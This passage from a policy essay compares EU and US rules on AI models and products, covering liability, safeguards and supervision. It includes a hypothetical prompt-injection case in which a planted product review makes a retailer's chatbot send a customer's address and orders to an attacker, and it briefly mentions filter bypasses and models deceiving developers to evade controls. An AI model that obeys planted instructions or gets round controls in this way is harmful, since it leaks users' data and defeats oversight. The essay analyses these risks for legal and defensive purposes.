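The ban that began on 2 December 2026 covers several layers at once. A provider breaks it by offering a system intended to make the forbidden images, or one that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result.

The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards in the weights (cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse) and outside them (filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection). Developers may choose any combination that demonstrably prevents the images or makes them sufficiently unlikely. Two products with the same weights could therefore differ in legal status if only one has a working filter.

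A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. A design studio that makes ordinary advertisements using an image generator with weak safeguards does not break it, though the generator's provider may.

The preamble also accepts testing for compliance where national law allows it. In at least some European countries, that could ease the kind of legal obstacle to testing that Kale, Portnoff and colleagues described in the United States.

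For open-weight models, the safeguards must be reasonable given how the developer releases the model, and must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". A filter that anyone can remove by deleting a line of code would probably fail that test. The developer has a better defence if producing the images required retraining the model.

### What the Code of Practice asks about safeguards

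The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for model providers to show they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way.

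The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of the most advanced models, not to providers of systems. But signatories agree to consider the software around a model, because that software affects how well safeguards work. The chapter suggests measures such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, screening inputs and outputs, and limiting API access to vetted users.

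Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the system prompt and describe the different versions of the model and how their safeguards differ. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. The AI Office should therefore be able to find out what the filters contribute in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which outsiders have had to piece together from system cards.

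The code also requires companies to state the conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold, and to update the report if a change to the model or its use seriously undermines that argument. For their most capable models, they normally have to update it at least every six months. These are good rules, but they mainly inform the AI Office, and a customer may never see the full report.

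The code also covers only large-scale risks, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It would not normally cover a leak of one customer's address or a chatbot's poor answer to one teenager in crisis.

The July amendment also affects who supervises the product. The AI Office usually supervises both the model and the system when the same company or corporate group makes them, as with ChatGPT. If a retailer builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model. A weakness that involves both layers could require the two regulators to share information.

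### Europe's new product liability rules

While the AI Act is mostly about preventing harm, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is about compensating people afterwards. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

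The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider foreseeable misuse, including the behaviour of children, and a company can't make a dangerous product acceptable just by listing warnings.

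A component can be a physical part, software or a connected digital service. If a chatbot injures someone because of a defective model, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the company that built the chatbot or the company that supplied the model. The victim doesn't have to work out how much each layer contributed, and the two companies can argue about their shares afterwards.

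A manufacturer normally isn't liable for defects that arise after a product leaves its control. But AI companies keep updating their products, so they remain liable for defects their updates introduce. They can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. A substantially modified product counts as a new one, so an AI system released years ago may fall under the new rules.

A later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This is sensible because a company might otherwise hesitate to add a better filter for fear of creating evidence against itself.

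The directive also covers products meant to prevent harm. A smoke alarm that fails to sound can be defective even if it never hurts anyone directly. A court might apply the same reasoning to ChatGPT's parental alerts, which failed to arrive in several of Common Sense Media's tests. A family would still have to connect the missing alert to an injury.

Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted personal data. Free users have the same rights as subscribers if the company supplies the product commercially. Contract terms can't reduce this liability, so the cap in OpenAI's old consumer terms, which could be as low as $100, wouldn't limit such a claim.

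Businesses can't use this remedy. A family may have a claim if an agent deletes its photographs, but an accounting firm that loses its files the same way has to rely on its contract or other national law.

The directive still doesn't cover privacy violations or purely financial losses on their own. It also excludes information as such, including the contents of an e-book. A company might argue that a chatbot's harmful advice is information, while the victim would say that the software producing it was defective. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two, which matters greatly for cases about self-harm.

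To help victims prove their case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant records, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The victim doesn't have to explain how a neural network works. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect was likely can be enough. A company that kept no record of which model and filters were running would find it harder to defend itself.

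### California's rules for developers and companion chatbots

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

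The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons or a model that escapes control. Most of the harms to individual users and customers described so far fall well below that level.

SB 53 lets developers choose most of their own thresholds, a weakness Singhal criticises in frontier safety frameworks generally. He adds that SB 53's definition of a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but leaves out whoever prompted or configured the model. An incident report that followed this definition closely could miss a permission setting that made the deception dangerous.

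California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to the operator, the company that offers the product, whichever model it uses. The operator must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. It must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. For users it knows are minors, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

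Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This lets users enforce these controls themselves, which SB 53 does not.

The law's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general chatbot with a memory may qualify. Customer service bots are exempt, and a simple homework helper may fall outside the law, even if a student tells it that she wants to hurt herself. Because some duties depend on knowing that a user is a minor, the law gives companies a reason not to check users' ages carefully.

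### Claims and data in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, including false claims about AI. In December 2024 it brought a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. According to the FTC, the company lacked the evidence to support that claim.

If a company claimed its app was "safe for general use", the FTC would consider what a reasonable customer understood by that and what evidence the company had when it made the claim. The company would be in a weak position if it had tested only the model. State attorneys general have similar powers, which eight of them used in their October 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

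A company that breaks a privacy promise about data retention can also be required to delete its trained models. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had kept pictures after promising to delete them when users closed their accounts. The company had to delete the pictures and the face recognition models it had built with them.

The United States has no general federal privacy law like Europe's GDPR. Businesses must instead follow state privacy laws, federal rules for fields such as health and banking, and state laws on notifying people of certain data breaches. A business may have to report a leak in one state but not in another, depending on the kind of information exposed.

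The table below summarises who usually has legal duties for each layer.

| Layer | European Union | United States | Usually responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | AI Act model rules; liability for defective components | SB 53 for frontier developers | Model developer |
| System prompt and filters | Sexual-image ban; product liability; Code of Practice for advanced models | SB 243 for companion chatbots | Company offering the product; model developer for its own filters |
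| Tool permissions | GDPR if personal data is involved; AI Act for high-risk uses from December 2027 | State data security laws; FTC | Company configuring the product |
| Logs | GDPR records; AI Act for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Mostly sector rules | Company running the product |
| Retention and training on chats | GDPR | State privacy laws; FTC if a company breaks its promises | Provider for consumer accounts; often the customer for business accounts |
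| Safety claims | Consumer protection law | FTC; state attorneys general; SB 53 for catastrophic risk | Company making the claim |

### Did the June order regulate a model or a product?

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its "Mythos and Fable models". The restriction applied to foreign people anywhere, including those Anthropic employed.

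The order's wording suggests that the government was regulating the model, because it covered both products despite their different filters. This approach had some logic, since researchers had just reported a way around Fable's filters, and an attacker who can reliably get past them has much the same hacking ability as a Mythos user.

But the order also covered access to the models, so it restricted a service that customers could use without receiving the weights. This restriction depended on each user's nationality, not on anything in the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers, including Americans. The suspension probably extended to everyone because Anthropic had no identity control that could quickly check each account holder's nationality.

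The government ended the order on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day with the same weights and a new classifier. If the government lifted the order because of the classifier, a change to the product ended a restriction on the model.

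That explanation doesn't work for Mythos, because its approved cyber users have access without those filters. Customer vetting is a more likely reason. Mayer Brown reports that the government had also authorised release to specific trusted partners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the original order. Anyone outside the talks can therefore only guess how much each safeguard counted.

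The order covered the model under both its product names, although the apparent solutions were to improve the filter and limit access to selected customers. A narrower order could have suspended only Fable's answers on cybersecurity. The government might reply that it had little time and no proof that such a restriction would hold. Still, people who used Fable to write reports lost access because of a weakness in its protection against hackers.

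### A leak at a retailer

Suppose a German clothing retailer builds a customer service chatbot on an American company's model, using the API. The chatbot can read product reviews, look up orders and open web addresses. An attacker posts a review containing a hidden instruction. When a customer named Anna asks whether a coat runs small, the chatbot reads the review, looks up her order and sends her name, home address and purchase history to the attacker's website.

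The retailer has the main responsibility to Anna. Under the GDPR it is the "controller", because it decided why and how to use her data, and it had to protect that data with security appropriate to the risk. The model developer is probably the retailer's "processor", a company that handles data on its behalf. As a processor, the developer must follow the retailer's instructions, secure its own service and help the retailer deal with a breach.

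| Who owes it | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Anna | Compensation if poor security caused her harm; a warning if the leak puts her at high risk |
| Retailer | Data protection authority | A report within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| Model developer | Retailer | The security and assistance required by law and their contract; prompt notice of any breach it discovers |
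| Model developer | Anna | Compensation only if it broke its own data protection duties or ignored the retailer's lawful instructions |
| Attacker | Anna and the retailer | Damages, if anyone can find the attacker |

The retailer can't avoid liability just by blaming the attacker. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's highest court ruled that the organisation has to prove its security was adequate, although a breach doesn't by itself prove otherwise. The court also accepted that fear of misuse can count as damage. Anna might therefore get compensation even if nobody has used her address yet, provided she can show that her fear is real and well founded.

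The authority would probably ask why a chatbot that reads public reviews could also send customer data to any website. Security agencies had warned about prompt injection for years, so the attack was foreseeable. The retailer would have a much better defence if it had blocked unknown addresses and limited what the chatbot could look up. An audit log would also help the retailer find out whether the same review had exposed other customers.

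Whether the retailer can recover its costs from the model developer depends mostly on the contract. If the developer warned that its API came without the prompt-injection safeguards in its own apps, the retailer will struggle to argue that it expected them. Even a successful claim may recover little if the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees.

The AI Act adds little for Anna. The retailer had to tell her she was talking to an AI, and the model developer had to give the retailer documentation. A clothing shop's chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so the Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems wouldn't apply even after December 2027.

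The new product liability rules wouldn't cover the leak itself, because they exclude privacy violations. They could apply if the same attack destroyed Anna's personal files, or if the leaked address led to a physical attack on her. In either case, she could try to claim against both companies, and a criminal's involvement wouldn't reduce what they owed for a defective product.

If Anna lived in California, she might have fewer rights. The state's privacy law lets people sue over a breach without proving financial loss, but only for certain kinds of data, such as a card number with its security code or an email address with its password. A home address and a list of coats wouldn't qualify. The FTC or the attorney general could still act if the retailer's security was unreasonable or its privacy promises were false. Neither SB 53 nor the companion chatbot law would apply.

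If the leaked material belonged to a company that bought uniforms from the retailer, the GDPR would protect any employees named in it but not the company's prices or order volumes. For those, the company would have to rely on its contract with the retailer.

### Three choices for regulators

Regulators can put duties on models, put duties on products, or require a minimum set of controls on every plan. They can also combine these approaches, as Europe already does with the first two.

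The case for regulating models is that few companies make the most advanced ones. The experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. These companies have the money and expertise for difficult tests, and correcting one model can protect thousands of products built on it. The developer of an open-weight model has full control of it only before release.

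But a model developer can't judge what every retailer will connect to its model. Rules based on computing power can also cover companies they weren't meant for. The same experts warned that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, many no longer close to the frontier. An open-weight developer couldn't meet a strict duty to prevent all misuse, because users can remove the safeguards, so such a duty would amount to a ban on publishing weights. A narrower duty to test for dangerous abilities and filter hazardous training data would preserve more openness but leave some misuse unprevented.

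Product rules put the duty on the company that chooses the tools, data and customers. This fits the retailer's leak, where one permission setting could have prevented the harm whatever the model did. The Next Web argues that a regulator can't learn from a well-aligned model who used it, with which data and under whose policy. The company running the product can keep those records.

Liability costs fall hardest on small developers. If a tutoring company with three employees were responsible for every failure of a model it rents, it could go out of business or be tempted to hide problems. Larger suppliers should therefore have to share test results, disclose known weaknesses and give notice of changes. From December 2027, the AI Act will require something similar for high-risk systems, with written agreements between suppliers and the companies that use their components. Regulators could extend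 a simpler version to ordinary chatbots.

Under the EU's product liability directive, a volunteer who publishes free open-source software outside any commercial activity isn't liable, but a business that builds it into a commercial product can be. This protects open development, though a small business that downloads a free model for its product may not realise that it has taken on the legal risk.

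Minimum controls on every plan would help people who can't negotiate their own terms. Regulators could require a crisis referral, a clear record of what an agent did, approval before irreversible actions and a working way to delete data. Large providers already have most of these features, so extending them to free accounts should cost less than developing them from scratch, as with Microsoft's security logs.

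Companies may add a required feature without making it work, as the tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts suggest. A fixed list of required features can also become outdated, and one list wouldn't suit both a therapy app and a program that sorts invoices. A required approval button does little if people click "yes" almost every time.

A better rule would specify the result and require evidence that the control achieves it. For example, it could require a provider to show that parents receive a crisis alert within a set time. To limit the cost, a small developer that used its model supplier's ready-made controls could rely on the supplier's evidence. Companies that host open-weight models commercially could have the same duties. The rule would still not cover someone running a model on a private computer, because no provider operates the controls.
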